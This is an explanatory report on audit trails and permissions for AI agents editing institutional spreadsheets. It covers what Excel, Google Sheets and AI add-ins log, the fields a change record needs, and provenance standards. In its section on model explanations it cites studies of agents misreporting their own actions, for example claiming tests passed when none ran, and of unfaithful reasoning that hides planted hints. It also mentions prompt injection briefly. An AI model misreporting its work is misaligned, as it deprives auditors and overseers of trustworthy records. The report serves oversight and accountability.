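# Audit trails and permissions for AI edits to institutional spreadsheets

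## How AI systems edit spreadsheets, and why institutions need a record

A spreadsheet is a grid of cells that hold figures and the formulas connecting them. Companies use spreadsheets to close their accounts, councils and hospitals to set budgets, and researchers to keep trial data. For decades people made nearly all the changes to these files, sometimes with a macro, a small program that repeats a fixed series of steps. In the mid-2020s software companies began to sell AI systems that take an instruction in ordinary language and choose which cells to change.

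A spreadsheet agent is an AI system that reads a workbook and changes it through a series of actions, on a person's instruction. The stakes are highest with an institutional spreadsheet, a workbook whose figures an organisation relies on for a decision, a report or a legal duty. If an agent alters one, an auditor may ask months later who changed a number and on whose authority. An audit trail is a time-ordered record that lets the auditor find out, and a change record is an entry in it that describes one edit.

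### How a workbook calculates

A workbook is a file of one or more sheets. Each cell in a sheet has an address made of a column letter and a row number, such as B2, and holds either a value that somebody typed or pasted, or a formula that computes a result from other cells. In Microsoft Excel, a formula begins with an equals sign and goes in the cell where its result should appear (University of Nottingham, *lab 9*, a class handout for beginners).

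A council's pay budget might keep the annual pay rise, 3%, in cell B2 of a sheet named Inputs. A second sheet lists 400 employees in rows 5 to 404, with their current salaries in column C. Cell D5 calculates the first employee's new salary with the formula `=C5*(1+Inputs!$B$2)`, and the same formula runs down the column. Column E calculates a pension contribution from each new salary. Twelve department totals add up columns D and E, and a grand total adds up the departments.

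Now somebody types 4% into B2. Excel recalculates the formulas that refer to B2, then the formulas that refer to those, and so on to the end of the chain. The 400 salaries change, and so do the 400 pension contributions, the twelve department totals and the grand total. The edit to B2 is a direct change. The 813 new results are derived changes, which follow from a direct change in another cell.

The dollar signs in the formula make the reference absolute, so it still points to B2 when somebody copies the formula down the column. Without them, the reference is relative and moves down one cell with each row, so row 6 takes its pay rise from B3 and row 7 from B4. If those cells are empty, Excel treats them as zero. The first employee then gets the rise, the other 399 keep last year's salary, and Excel shows no error message.

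An agent can also overwrite a formula without changing how the sheet looks. Suppose D5 shows 41,200 and an agent replaces its formula with the typed number 41,200. When the council changes the pay rise again, D5 will still show 41,200.

*Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues, 2026) traces this difficulty to the spreadsheet itself. In ordinary software, the running application is separate from the code that produced it, and a reviewer can read the code. In a spreadsheet, the computation and its result are the same object. An agent's decisions exist as values and formulas in a file that the user owns and is responsible for.

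A separate record is needed because a cell shows only its current formula. Anyone can click on the cell and read that formula, but they can't see the earlier one, when it was changed or who asked for the change.

### From a request to an edit

Suppose the budget officer asks an agent to "apply the 4% pay settlement from September". The agent's language model works on text, so the software around it must first supply the workbook's sheet names, cell addresses, formulas and values as text. It rarely supplies everything. For instance, ChatGPT's spreadsheet add-in processes the prompt, any attachments and "relevant spreadsheet context", according to OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT for Excel and Google Sheets*. If the software leaves out a sheet containing a note about exempt staff, the note can't affect the model's edits.

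Next the model drafts a plan, which the user may not see. It can then edit the spreadsheet in two ways. It can issue a tool call, a structured request that names an operation, a range and the new content, which ordinary program code carries out. Or it can write a script, often in Python, that makes many changes in one run. The spreadsheet program then recalculates, and the agent can read the new results and may make further edits. One sentence from the budget officer can therefore lead to dozens of edits, some of which correct earlier ones.

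Much of what an institution would later want to know happens after the request and before the agent writes to the workbook. The council's financial year runs from April to March, so a rise in September covers seven months of twelve. The officer didn't specify how to account for this, so an agent could keep 4% in B2 and add a column that counts the months, or replace 4% with 2.33%, which is seven-twelfths of it. Either way, an employee on 30,000 costs 30,700 this year. But that employee's salary at the end of the year is 31,200, and a workbook built the second way would carry 30,700 forward as the starting point for the next budget.

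Sabouri and colleagues gave eight participants a trial agent inside Excel and a restocking task for a food warehouse. Three had trouble turning their goals into concrete instructions, which left key choices to the agent. Four said that the computed values hid the logic behind them. They could read the formulas by clicking into cells one by one, but could not do this across a large range. The participants were aged 26 to 30 and mostly from computer science or electrical engineering, so they do not represent an accounts department. However, the trial agent paused at each step, described it in plain language and highlighted the affected cells, so they had more information than someone who receives a finished sheet.

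Agents' error rate is harder to state. The same paper gives success rates of 44–70% on realistic benchmarks, but these are for research systems older than the models on sale in late 2026, and current rates are probably much higher. Institutions need a record even if errors are rare, because they have to be able to explain correct figures too.

### Four routes into a workbook

AI edits reach a workbook by four main routes, and the route determines which software makes the change and can therefore log it.

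Some spreadsheet makers build an AI assistant into the program, as Microsoft has with Copilot in Excel and Google has with Gemini in Sheets. Copilot's agent mode became generally available in Excel on Windows in January 2026, according to Microsoft's *What's New in Excel (January 2026)*. It worked only with files in the cloud until a month later, when Microsoft extended it to workbooks on a user's own computer or a network share (Shirolkar, 2026, *Agent mode in Excel now works with your local files*). By the spring, users could switch Copilot between a setting that only answers questions and one that edits the file. Microsoft's *What's New in Excel (April 2026)* lists editing as the default for many users.

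Microsoft has since extended Copilot's accounting features. Its November update, reproduced in Releasebot's *Excel Updates & Release Notes* (2026), added skills that reconcile accounts and draft journal entries for customers in Frontier, an early-access programme. On an iPhone, Copilot can now continue a task in the cloud after the user puts the phone away. Users can also choose the underlying model, including OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol and, through Frontier, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. A log that records only "Copilot" would therefore not show which company's model made an edit. Microsoft's own finance department uses Copilot in planning, accounting, tax, compliance and treasury, according to Microsoft's *Copilot in Excel built for the era of frontier finance* (2026). This is a vendor's account of its own product and doesn't measure the quality of the edits, but it does show that agents are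 used in institutional spreadsheets.

An add-in from another company runs inside the spreadsheet program, usually as a side panel. OpenAI offers one for Excel and Google Sheets on every plan from free to enterprise. Anthropic's works in Excel and comes with all its paid plans. According to Anthropic's product page *Claude for Microsoft 365*, the add-in builds formulas across several sheets and highlights the cells it has edited. One company's program holds the workbook and another company's system holds the conversation that led to the edit, so anyone who wants a full record of an edit has to combine the two.

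An agent can also run outside the spreadsheet program and send it commands through an interface, a set of operations that one program offers to others. Microsoft and Google both provide such interfaces for workbooks stored in their clouds, and a program with the right credentials can write to cells even when nobody has the file open. OpenAI's agent Codex runs outside Excel, in the ChatGPT desktop app, but according to OpenAI it edits an open workbook through the ChatGPT add-in for Excel, and it also uses code and local files that the user provides.

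Finally, an agent can rewrite the file itself. A modern Excel file is a compressed bundle of text documents, and a short script can open the bundle, change a formula and save it without running Excel. Excel therefore can't log the individual edits. The workbook also isn't recalculated. A common script library writes a formula without computing it, so the cell has an outdated result, or none, until a spreadsheet program next opens the file. A user may not know that an agent edited the file this way. OpenAI cautions that Codex may not control Excel directly for every spreadsheet request, which presumably means that it sometimes works on the file with code instead.

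The products differ a good deal in what they log along these routes, and each has gaps.

### JPMorgan's value-at-risk model

The risks of basing a large decision on a loosely controlled workbook were clear long before spreadsheet agents existed. The example here is from 2012 and did not involve AI.

JPMorgan Chase's Chief Investment Office held a large portfolio of credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether borrowers pay their debts. The office measured the portfolio's risk with a value-at-risk model, which estimates how much a portfolio could lose over a set period at a chosen level of confidence. A mathematician in London built a new version of the model. After the portfolio lost billions, a management task force at the bank examined the model in an appendix to its January 2013 report. Kwak (2013) quotes the central passages in *The Importance of Excel*.

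The model ran on a series of Excel spreadsheets that staff completed "by a process of copying and pasting data from one spreadsheet to another". A pasted number has no link to its source, so a reader cannot tell from the cell whether it came from the right sheet or the right day. The bank's Model Review Group noticed the manual process and said that the office should automate it, but approved the model anyway. When the group reviewed the model again after the losses, it found that the office still had not automated the process.

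The task force also found an error in a formula. To measure how far a rate had moved, the modeller meant to divide the change by the average of the old and new rates, but the spreadsheet divided it by their sum. If a rate rises from 2% to 3%, the change is one percentage point. Dividing that by the average, 2.5%, gives a relative move of 40%, while dividing it by the sum, 5%, gives 20%. The sum of two numbers is always twice their average, so the mistake halved every result. The task force concluded that the error had probably muted volatility by a factor of two and lowered the value-at-risk figure. The values displayed in the sheet would not have revealed the error, because a move of 20% looks as reasonable as one of 40%.

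The bank disclosed a loss of about $2 billion in May 2012. The SEC, the US securities regulator, put the eventual loss at nearly $6 billion in its order on the case. The money was lost on the trades, which the formula made look safer than they were. Nobody has shown how much smaller the loss would have been with the right divisor, and the task force said only that the formula "likely" affected the risk figure.

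The case is not isolated. *Anatomy of a Spreadsheet Failure, Analysing the EuSpRIG Horror Story Corpus* (2026), a study of documented failures that the European Spreadsheet Risks Interest Group has collected, cites the JPMorgan report and a spreadsheet error that exposed the personal details of everyone who worked for Northern Ireland's police. The force faced a £750,000 fine for that error.

### What happened, who was allowed, who answers

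An inquiry into a case like JPMorgan's has to establish what happened to the figures, who was allowed to change them, and who is responsible for the result. People tend to treat these as one question, but fully answering one can leave the others unanswered.

An audit trail is used to establish what happened. It can be thin when a person edits the spreadsheet, because whoever typed a formula can often explain it. When an AI agent makes the edit, the person who gave the instruction may never have looked at the cell. The trail then depends on attribution, which means linking the change to both the AI system that made it and the person who asked for or approved it. A record that names only the budget officer credits her with a formula she did not write, and one that names only the AI product leaves out the person who requested the change.

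Many AI agents work by delegated access, meaning they act with the permissions of the person using them. If a finance director can alter every sheet in the budget, so can the director's agent, even when the task concerns one cell. This conflicts with least privilege, the principle of giving a user or system only the access its current task needs. The excess access matters most when the agent makes a mistake, such as treating text in an imported file as an instruction (security researchers call this prompt injection).

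Separation of duties is an older safeguard, under which the person who prepares or configures something may not also approve it. At JPMorgan the modeller reported to a trader, who wrote to him in January 2012 to keep up the pressure, according to a task force passage quoted in Business Insider's *How The London Whale Debacle Is Partly The Result Of An Error*. A separate group reviewed the model, but the people who wanted it approved were close to the person who built it. Agents make the rule harder to apply. If the budget officer asks an agent for an edit and then accepts it, it is more natural to say that she approved her own work than that she reviewed the agent's, because the agent acted on her instruction and with her permissions.

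JPMorgan's board assigned responsibility according to people's roles rather than who had typed the formula. According to JPMorgan Chase's *Form 8-K* (2013), the board stated that the chief executive, Jamie Dimon, bore "ultimate responsibility for the failures", and set his pay for 2012 at $11.5 million, half the previous year's. The bank also replaced the office's senior managers and recovered pay from those most directly involved. An audit trail can establish that an agent wrote a formula at a certain minute at the budget officer's request, but the institution has to make rules before anything goes wrong to determine whether she, the manager who signed off the budget, or the owner of the workbook is responsible for it.

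## What the record of a single change must contain

An institution can apply its rules on responsibility only if it knows what the agent did to the cell, and the figures alone may not show that. A hypothetical health department budgets for 40 clinics on a sheet named Clinics, with one clinic per row in rows 5 to 44. Column D holds expected visits, column E the cost per visit and column F the clinic's budget. The formula in F17 is `=D17*E17*(1+Assumptions!$B$4)`, where cell B4 of the Assumptions sheet holds the inflation rate. With 20,000 visits in D17, $45 in E17 and 2.5% inflation, the budget is $900,000 × 1.025, or $922,500.

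A budget analyst asks an agent to raise the inflation assumption to 3.2%. The agent changes B4, but it also replaces the formula for a clinic's budget in F17 with the constant 928,800. The formula would have given the same figure (900,000 × 1.032), so a log that records only values shows nothing wrong. Months later the department sets inflation at 4%. The other 39 budgets rise, but F17 stays at $928,800 instead of rising to $936,000, leaving the clinic $7,200 short.

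Real agents make the same kind of substitution. In *MBABench*, Yen, Poeltl and colleagues (2026) had agents build financial workbooks from scratch. They found that Anthropic's and OpenAI's Excel agents tended to enter numbers where a professional would write formulas, though the numbers were usually correct. In a trading simulation of more than 1,000 rows, Anthropic's web agent pasted in results it had calculated elsewhere. Checking the values could not have caught this, but an AI judge that assessed the whole workbook did. The study tested only new workbooks, and newer AI models have since overtaken the ones it used, so it doesn't show how often agents make edits like the one to F17.

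### The fields

*Audit and change analysis of spreadsheets* (Nash, Smith and Adler, 2008) presented tools for the OpenOffice spreadsheet program that showed when a cell changed, its original and new contents, and who changed it. The record of an agent's edit must also show which model acted, what input it received and who accepted the result.

A full record of the edit to F17 might look like this. The names and identifiers are invented.

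| Field | Entry for this edit | Later question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Workbook and version | Clinic budget 2027, version 41 before the task and 42 after | Which copy did the agent edit? |
| Sheet and cell | Clinics, F17, clinic code C-113 | Whose budget is this? |
| Old formula | `=D17*E17*(1+Assumptions!$B$4)` | How did the cell get its result before? |
| New formula | None; constant 928,800 | Will the cell respond to the next change in inflation? |
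| Old value | 922,500 at the start of the task; 928,800 just before this edit | What figure did people rely on until then? |
| New value | 928,800 | How far did the budget move? |
| Time | 16 November 2026, 10:42:07 UTC | Did a report go out before or after the edit? |
| AI system and model version | Budget add-in 3.1, with the vendor's exact model identifier | Which other workbooks did the same model edit? |
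| Requesting person | R. Okafor, budget analyst | Who set the task? |
| Prompt | "Raise inflation from 2.5% to 3.2%" | Did anyone ask for this edit? |
| Source data used | D17, E17, Assumptions!B4 and the inflation memo of 12 November | Where did the inputs come from? |
| Action taken | Wrote a constant to one cell; second of two edits | What operation did the software carry out? |
| Approver | L. Meyer, finance manager, 11:05; saw the agent's summary and the new total | Who accepted the result, and on what information? |
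| Task identifier | T-388 | What else changed under the same request? |

Anyone who reads the two formula fields can see that a calculation is gone, even though the budget is right that day. The fields also help when a formula is still there but wrong. In another case from Yen and colleagues, an agent added up the wrong run of quarters, and the answer was still right because the quarterly figures were so close together.

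The old value has two entries because the order of the edits matters. If the agent changes B4 first, Excel recalculates the formula in F17 to 928,800, and the agent then replaces the formula with the same number. A log that keeps only changes of value might have no entry for this edit. Recording the type of value doesn't help. Microsoft's *Excel.ChangedEventDetail interface* lets an add-in read the value and its type before and after an edit, but the types are categories such as text, number and error, and F17 holds a number both times. A separate Excel event supplies the previous formula, according to Microsoft's *Excel.FormulaChangedEventDetail interface*. That event has no field for the new formula, so the logging software has to read it from the cell.

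The prompt field should contain the user's request, the conversation before it, and any instructions added by the software around the model. A request such as "Do the same for the other sheet" means little without the earlier conversation. In *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) describe an imagined complaint about a bank's mortgage chatbot. The bank's investigators need the model version, the prompt templates and settings in force at the time, and the approvals behind them. The paper notes that in many organisations this material is spread over configuration files, development logs and email threads.

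They also want each approval recorded as a separate entry, with its reasons and scope. In the clinic example, Meyer approved a task after seeing a summary and a total. That is weaker evidence of review than approval of the formula change itself, and a reader couldn't tell the difference if the entry gave only the approver's name. The requester and the approver need separate fields even when they are the same person, so that a reader can see that nobody else checked the work.

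A health department may not want patient data from source documents copied into a log. *AuditWeave* (Nakrani, 2026), a software library for recording AI-assisted work, can instead record a hash of each document, which is a short code calculated from its contents. An auditor who later obtains the document can recalculate the hash and confirm that it is the same document, byte for byte. The department still has to keep the document, because nobody can rebuild it from the hash.

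### Direct and derived changes

When the agent raises B4, Excel recalculates the other 39 clinics' budgets and the grand total, so one direct change produces 40 derived changes. The edit to F17 is a second direct change, but it is hard to pick out in a list of 42 changed values because F17 rises by 0.68%, just as every other clinic's budget does.

Labelling the changes makes the fault easy to find. The request called for one direct change and the record contains two.

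Hunt (2009), in *An approach for the automated risk assessment of structural differences between spreadsheets*, made much the same distinction between edits and recalculated results. Hunt's example of a typical accident resembles the clinic edit. Somebody replaces a formula with a number to work around a known error in the source data, then saves the file.

Software can tell direct changes from derived ones by comparing each cell's contents before and after the task. If the formula is the same but the result is different, the change is derived. A few derived changes are not caused by a direct change, such as a new result from a formula that uses today's date, and the record should give their cause.

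An institution need not store every derived change, because it can recalculate them from a saved version of the workbook. Storing the figures people rely on, such as the grand total, is still sensible because Microsoft's *Overview of formulas in Excel* warns that results can differ slightly between some types of processor. Reviewers may also want to see how cells depend on each other. Two participants in the trial by Sabouri and colleagues asked for formulas, references and dependencies to appear up front, so that they could audit how a change spread as well as which values changed.

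### When F17 is no longer F17

A cell address describes a position in the sheet, and inserting a row can change which data is there. If a colleague inserts a row above row 10 for a new clinic, clinic C-113 moves from row 17 to row 18, and the clinic above it moves into row 17. An auditor who then looks up F17 finds a sound formula for a different clinic.

Inserting a row can also cause false alarms. If somebody adds a row at the top of the Assumptions sheet, the inflation rate moves to B5 and Excel rewrites every reference to it. The dollar signs don't prevent this, because they matter only when somebody copies a formula. Comparing the formulas' text would then flag 39 budget formulas that nobody had edited.

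Pairing the address with a workbook version solves part of the problem, since F17 in version 41 always means the same cell. To follow that cell into later versions, the trail also needs an entry for each inserted or deleted row. According to Microsoft's *Excel.WorksheetChangedEventArgs interface*, an Excel add-in can tell an inserted row from an ordinary edit and see which way the cells shifted. The same event includes a worksheet identifier, which is safer to record than the tab name because users can change the name. Sorting is harder to follow because it rearranges clinics without inserting anything, so the record above also includes the clinic code.

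### One entry for a copied formula

Column F contains 40 versions of one formula, which in ordinary notation differ only in their row numbers. Excel has a second notation, R1C1, that describes a reference by its distance from the formula. Microsoft gives the example R[-2]C, which means the cell two rows up in the same column, while R2C2 without brackets always means the second row and second column. In this notation, every budget formula on the Clinics sheet is identical:

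`=RC[-2]*RC[-1]*(1+Assumptions!R4C2)`

The formula multiplies the cell two columns to the left by the cell one column to the left, then applies the rate in row 4, column 2 of Assumptions. *On the Refinement of Spreadsheet Smells by means of Structure Information* (2018) calls two cells copy-equivalent if their R1C1 formulas match. A change record can therefore give one formula and the range it fills instead of 40 formulas.

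Hunt's method divides a sheet into rectangles of cells that share an R1C1 formula, and lists each rectangle's position, size and content. Column F starts as one rectangle and ends as three:

| Version | Starts at | Rows | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41 | F5 | 40 | Budget formula |
| 42 | F5 | 12 | Budget formula |
| 42 | F17 | 1 | Constant |
| 42 | F18 | 27 | Budget formula |

The compact entry is easier to check than the long one because a lone constant splits the block in two. Software can compress the connections between cells in a similar way. *Efficient and Compact Spreadsheet Formula Graphs* (2023) gives the example of a column whose formulas all refer to one cell containing a currency conversion rate. A single pattern can represent the whole column's dependence on that cell.

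### Scripts that alter many cells

Suppose the agent had used a script to rewrite all of column F. The record would need to include the script, which shows the rule behind the changes, and the altered cells, because the script's effect depends on the data it ran on. A script that skips rows with an empty visits cell, for example, might alter 40 budgets one day and 38 the next.

The record needs both the script and the cell changes it made. A parent entry holds the script's full text, the files it read, its start and finish times and any error messages. Below it, each block of cells with the same change gets one entry, with its range and its old and new formulas, and any cell that departs from the pattern gets its own entry. Every entry carries the task identifier. Agents often correct their own work, so the trail should also keep intermediate runs. Otherwise an auditor would see a cell's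 final state but not the failed attempts before it.

Excel's change events are a poor source for the lower layer. They provide before-and-after values only when an edit affects a single cell. For formulas, Microsoft's *Excel.WorksheetFormulaChangedEventArgs interface* states that the list of details is undefined if the changes exceed a size limit. An add-in could then detect that something on the sheet had changed, but not what. A script that rewrites the file without opening Excel triggers no events.

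It is more reliable to save a copy of the workbook before the script runs and compare it with the result. Hunt's approach saves space by reducing each block of typed values to a checksum, a short code that almost always changes when any value in the block does. But the checksum alone can't show which cell changed or what it used to contain. Anyone who may need to restore an old figure should keep the earlier copy.

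### Mapping the edit to W3C PROV

Excel, an AI vendor and a document store will each record an edit in different terms. *PROV-DM* (2013), a World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) standard, offers a common vocabulary for the history of a piece of data. It has three basic types. An entity is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a file or one version of a cell. An activity happens over a period of time and uses or produces entities. An agent bears some form of responsibility for an activity, an entity or another agent's activity. "Agent" is a broader term here than in "spreadsheet agent" because it covers both Okafor, an agent of the type "person", and the AI system, an agent of the type "software agent".

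F17 before the edit and F17 after it are two entities, because their contents differ. In PROV's notation, the core of the clinic record looks like this:

```
entity(ex:F17-v41, [ex:content="=D17*E17*(1+Assumptions!$B$4)"])
entity(ex:F17-v42, [ex:content="928800"])
activity(ex:edit2)
agent(ex:assistant, [prov:type='prov:SoftwareAgent'])
agent(ex:okafor, [prov:type='prov:Person'])
used(ex:edit2, ex:B4-v42)
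wasGeneratedBy(ex:F17-v42, ex:edit2)
wasDerivedFrom(ex:F17-v42, ex:F17-v41, [prov:type='prov:Revision'])
wasAssociatedWith(ex:edit2, ex:assistant)
actedOnBehalfOf(ex:assistant, ex:okafor, ex:edit2)
```

The edit used the new inflation rate and generated a revised version of F17. The AI system carried out the edit on Okafor's behalf. Under W3C's definition of delegation, the party that delegates keeps some responsibility for the outcome. The standard doesn't specify how much, so the department's own rules must.

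PROV's "derivation" can mislead a spreadsheet user, because it means that one entity influenced the making of another in the past. The constant 928,800 may well derive from the 3.2% in B4 in this sense, since the agent presumably used the rate to calculate it. But the cell no longer updates when B4 changes. A diagram that linked the two cells without showing their contents would look the same for a formula and a pasted number. The `content` attribute shows the difference, but attributes are optional in PROV.

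PROV also has no relation for approval, so the department can record Meyer's sign-off as a second activity that used version 42 of the workbook. AuditWeave has a dedicated entry type for sign-offs that Nakrani calls an attestation. A PROV bundle groups a set of statements and records who made them. Excel's record of the write and the AI vendor's record of the conversation can go in separate bundles, so an auditor can see which company supplied which facts.

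### What the model's own explanation is worth

Agents usually finish a task with a summary, which here might read, "I updated inflation to 3.2% and refreshed the affected budgets." If Okafor asks about F17, the agent may add a reason, perhaps that it fixed the figure to prevent a rounding difference. An auditor can check the summary against the log, but the reason is harder to check because a log of writes doesn't record why the model made them.

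Even an agent's own summary of its work can leave out most of what it did. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared coding agents' final reports with logs of their actions, using a collection of 5,851 sessions. On average, a report referred to 9.4% of the actions. Much of this gap is unavoidable, since a typical session had 59 actions and a typical report made four claims. More worrying for an auditor, the further an agent departed from its stated plan, the more its report resembled the plan instead of the work. One agent reported that all tests had passed when the log showed only searches through the test files.

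The study didn't test spreadsheet agents, which may behave differently. But users of other agents describe similar problems. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a taxonomy of failures in delegated work, classified 679 cases, or 10.3%, as ones where the agent misreported its own actions. One user found that an agent had left one of 15 files unchanged despite reporting otherwise. The percentage is a share of reported failures, so it doesn't measure how often agents misreport their actions overall.

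A second AI model may not reliably check the first. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich had a model judge whether the logs supported each of 99 claims made by the agents. The model accepted 67% of the claims, while a human coder accepted 36%.

The evidence on the reasons models give comes mostly from research on chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning a model writes before its answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) calls an explanation faithful if it identifies all the causally important factors and correctly describes how they led to the decision. Researchers can test for this by planting a factor. In one experiment the paper reviews, they put an answer in the prompt as a hint and asked models to justify their choices. The models usually gave the planted answer, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint only about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1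 about 39%.

In another experiment, researchers examined what Claude 3.5 Haiku computed internally when it added 36 and 59. The model combined a calculation with something like a lookup table for sums of numbers near 36 and near 60. When asked how it got the answer, it described the method taught in schools, adding digit by digit and carrying the one. It got the sum right but described its method incorrectly, with no sign that it was hiding anything.

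These are old models, and Barez and colleagues acknowledge an argument that hint tests can overstate the problem. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) summarises the research as showing that reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem before answering, are more faithful than others "but far from perfect". So an explanation may well be true, but an auditor can't tell from its wording.

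The department should therefore log the explanation word for word, as a statement by the model, with the time and the question that prompted it. It should fill the "action taken" field from the log of the software that carried out the write, never from the agent's summary. The statement is still useful because it shows what Meyer had read before approving the task, and an auditor can start by checking where it conflicts with the software's log.

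The agent's explanation can also suggest a test. If the agent attributed the edit to a rounding difference, the department can run the same prompt on a copy of version 41 with the rounding removed and see whether the agent still overwrites F17. This requires the saved workbook, the full prompt and the exact model version, which the vendor may have withdrawn by then. The department would also need many runs, because models can act differently each time. Even then, the results would show what tends to trigger the behaviour but wouldn't prove what caused the edit on 16 November.

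## What Excel, Google Sheets and AI add-ins record today

No single log in Excel, Google Sheets or the main AI add-ins contains every field of the clinic record, so the department would have to assemble it from three places. The workbook's edit history shows what changed in the cells. The AI tool's activity log contains the request and the steps the model took. The organisation's central audit log shows who used which tool on which file. Each log has its own retention period and gaps.

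The edit to F17 is a useful test of each log because an auditor would need both the old formula and the prompt to see what went wrong.

### Excel's edit history

Excel's Show Changes pane lists edits to a workbook, newest first. Each entry gives the editor's name, the cell, the time, the change and the previous value. According to Microsoft's *Show changes made in a workbook*, the pane covers edits from Excel on the web, on computers and on phones, and goes back 365 days. If Okafor had typed 928,800 over the formula herself, a colleague could right-click F17 a week later and see that she had made the change.

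A year of history is too short to cover a budget from planning to close. If the department's budget follows the calendar year, an entry from 16 November 2026 disappears from the pane six weeks before the 2027 budget year ends. Workbooks with many edits may lose entries sooner. At launch the pane went back only 60 days, and Microsoft warned that a high volume of edits could shorten that period.

Excel's Show Changes pane records changes to values and formulas, including moves, sorts, insertions and deletions. According to Microsoft's *Get help with Show Changes in Excel*, it leaves out changes to formatting, charts, shapes, filters and hidden cells, as well as operations on PivotTables, which summarise rows of data by category. These edits can mislead a reader without altering any numbers. If an agent hides the row for clinic C-113, a manager reading a printout won't see the clinic, and the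 pane won't show that the row was hidden.

A bigger problem for AI edits is that the pane can omit the previous value when code or an add-in, such as Claude's or ChatGPT's, made the change. It might show that F17 became 928,800 at 10:42, but not what the cell held before. Microsoft doesn't say how often this happens, so an institution would have to test the add-in it uses.

The whole pane can also go blank. An edit from an old or one-time-purchase version of Excel clears it. Using a feature that Excel doesn't fully support when several people share a file can also clear it, as can uploading, copying or replacing the file. An agent that rewrites the file with a script may therefore erase everyone's history when it replaces the old file with the new one. Users can also clear the pane on purpose from the File menu in Excel for the web, which permanently removes the list for everybody.

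Version History survives such a reset. It keeps earlier copies of the whole workbook, so an auditor could open version 41 and read the old formula in F17. The copies include the formatting and charts that Show Changes leaves out. But many edits can fall between two saved versions, and the copies don't show which edits came from an agent. The number of copies depends on the storage settings in SharePoint or OneDrive, Microsoft's cloud storage services. People with the right permission can delete old copies.

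### Which AI edits get a label

Until the spring of 2026, Excel's history didn't distinguish Copilot's edits from those of the person using it. In May, Microsoft added a small flag and a Copilot icon to Copilot's entries in Excel for the web, according to *What is New in Excel for May 2026* (2026). Collab365's *Excel flags changes made by its Copilot AI* reported that desktop versions were to follow. By November, early testers on Windows were getting cards that group Copilot's edits into a summary, according to Releasebot. The summary saves time when a task involves dozens of edits, but a reviewer would still need to open the card to notice one stray constant.

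Microsoft announced the label only for Copilot, and its monthly updates from August to November don't extend it to other companies' add-ins. If Okafor selects Claude Fable 5.2 inside Copilot, the entry carries a Copilot label, but if she uses the same model through Anthropic's add-in, the entry probably carries only her name. The Copilot label doesn't appear to identify the underlying model.

In August 2026, Microsoft began letting Excel users ask Copilot about a workbook's history. According to *What is New in Excel for August 2026* (2026), Copilot can summarise recent edits, identify who made them, explain how people and AI have changed the workbook, and undo specific edits or restore formulas. One of Microsoft's sample prompts is "What changes has Copilot made to this workbook?"

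Microsoft's *Review the change history of your workbook with Copilot in Excel* warns that Copilot reports only changes in the workbook's history. Copilot may therefore miss its own edits from before the label existed. A user looking for all AI edits could also get a correct answer about Copilot but overlook edits made by another add-in. An auditor should use the function for a quick search and then check the Show Changes pane itself.

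### Files outside the cloud

Copilot can edit files on a user's own computer, and in July Releasebot listed support for workbooks with AutoSave turned off. It is unclear whether Show Changes, Excel's edit history, covers these edits. When the feature launched, Microsoft required the workbook to be in OneDrive or SharePoint. Microsoft doesn't repeat that requirement in its current help pages, but it doesn't promise a history for local files either.

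Version History depends on cloud storage as well. An institution that keeps budgets on a network drive should assume it has no cell-by-cell history until a test shows otherwise. It would have to recover the old formula from a backup and the request from the AI tool's log. If the nightly backup ran before Okafor started work, comparing it with the current file would show the agent's edits together with everything else people changed that day, without separating them.

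### Google Sheets

Google Sheets has a similar pair of tools. A user can right-click a cell and choose "Show edit history" to step back through its earlier contents, with each editor's name and the time of each edit. This history may omit inserted and deleted rows and columns, formatting changes, and changes in formula results.

Leaving out recalculated formula results keeps the history short, but a clinic manager who wants to know why a budget figure changed will find no record of the change in that cell's history and has to trace the formula back to B4.

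Version history in Sheets shows earlier states of the whole file, with each editor's changes in a different colour. Google sometimes merges older versions to save space, so a state that existed for only a few minutes can disappear. A copy of the file starts a new history.

Neither tool was designed to record prompts. In 2025 Google gave administrators a separate log of how people use Gemini in its office apps. It records who used which feature, in which app and when, but not the text of the prompt or the contents of the cells. Google keeps these logs for about six months. The log might confirm that Okafor used Gemini in Sheets that morning, but not that Gemini overwrote F17.

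Before relying on either history, an institution should use Gemini and any add-in to edit a test file, then check whose name appears on the edits. If the AI's edits appear under the user's name alone, an auditor can match them to the Gemini log only by comparing times.

### Log sheets inside the workbook

Some add-ins keep a log in the workbook itself. Anthropic's Excel add-in can create a sheet named Claude Log as the first tab and add a row for each exchange, with the date, a summary of the request, what Claude did and the result. According to Anthropic, the feature is off by default. The setting applies to every workbook a user opens with the same browser profile, but it doesn't transfer with the file, so the log in a shared workbook will omit sessions by anyone who hasn't turned it on.

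The rows are also Claude's own summaries of its work, so a row could leave out the lost formula in F17.

DataSnipper makes an Excel add-in for auditors and finance teams. Its agent logs each action in a separate row, according to DataSnipper's *Excel Agents Audit/Activity Log*, whereas Claude Log has one row per chat message. Logging is on by default, but any user can turn it off for themselves in the settings. Customers who want to prevent this need to ask about the organisation-wide control. A separate button hides the log sheet without stopping the recording.

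Anyone who receives the workbook can read a log sheet without an administrator's help. However, the Claude Log sheet is ordinary workbook content, so anyone who can edit the file can alter a row or delete the sheet.

Anthropic's add-in also writes a random identifier into the workbook when its pane opens, so that it can recognise the file later. The identifier contains no user name or conversation, but its presence shows that somebody opened the add-in in that workbook or in an earlier file it was copied from.

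An institution can't use the conversations as its audit trail because they stay in browser storage on the user's device, where the user can delete them. They are also lost if the computer is rebuilt. After Microsoft's updates in September and October 2026, some Windows users could no longer reach their earlier chats from the add-in.

### Claude's telemetry

Anthropic's add-in can send telemetry (records of prompts, model calls and actions) to a server that the institution runs, in the widely used OpenTelemetry format. The institution then decides how long to keep the records and who can read them. Claude Enterprise customers can use this feature, and so can organisations that reach Claude through a cloud provider such as Amazon Bedrock or through their own gateway, a server that passes requests on to the model.

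Each user request produces a tree of records, which OpenTelemetry calls spans. Okafor's request might look like this:

```
agent.query                   the request and the workbook's address
├─ agent.stream               first call to the model
│  └─ agent.tool_execution    reads the inflation rate and budgets
└─ agent.stream               second call to the model
   └─ agent.tool_execution    runs a script that changes B4 and F17
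```

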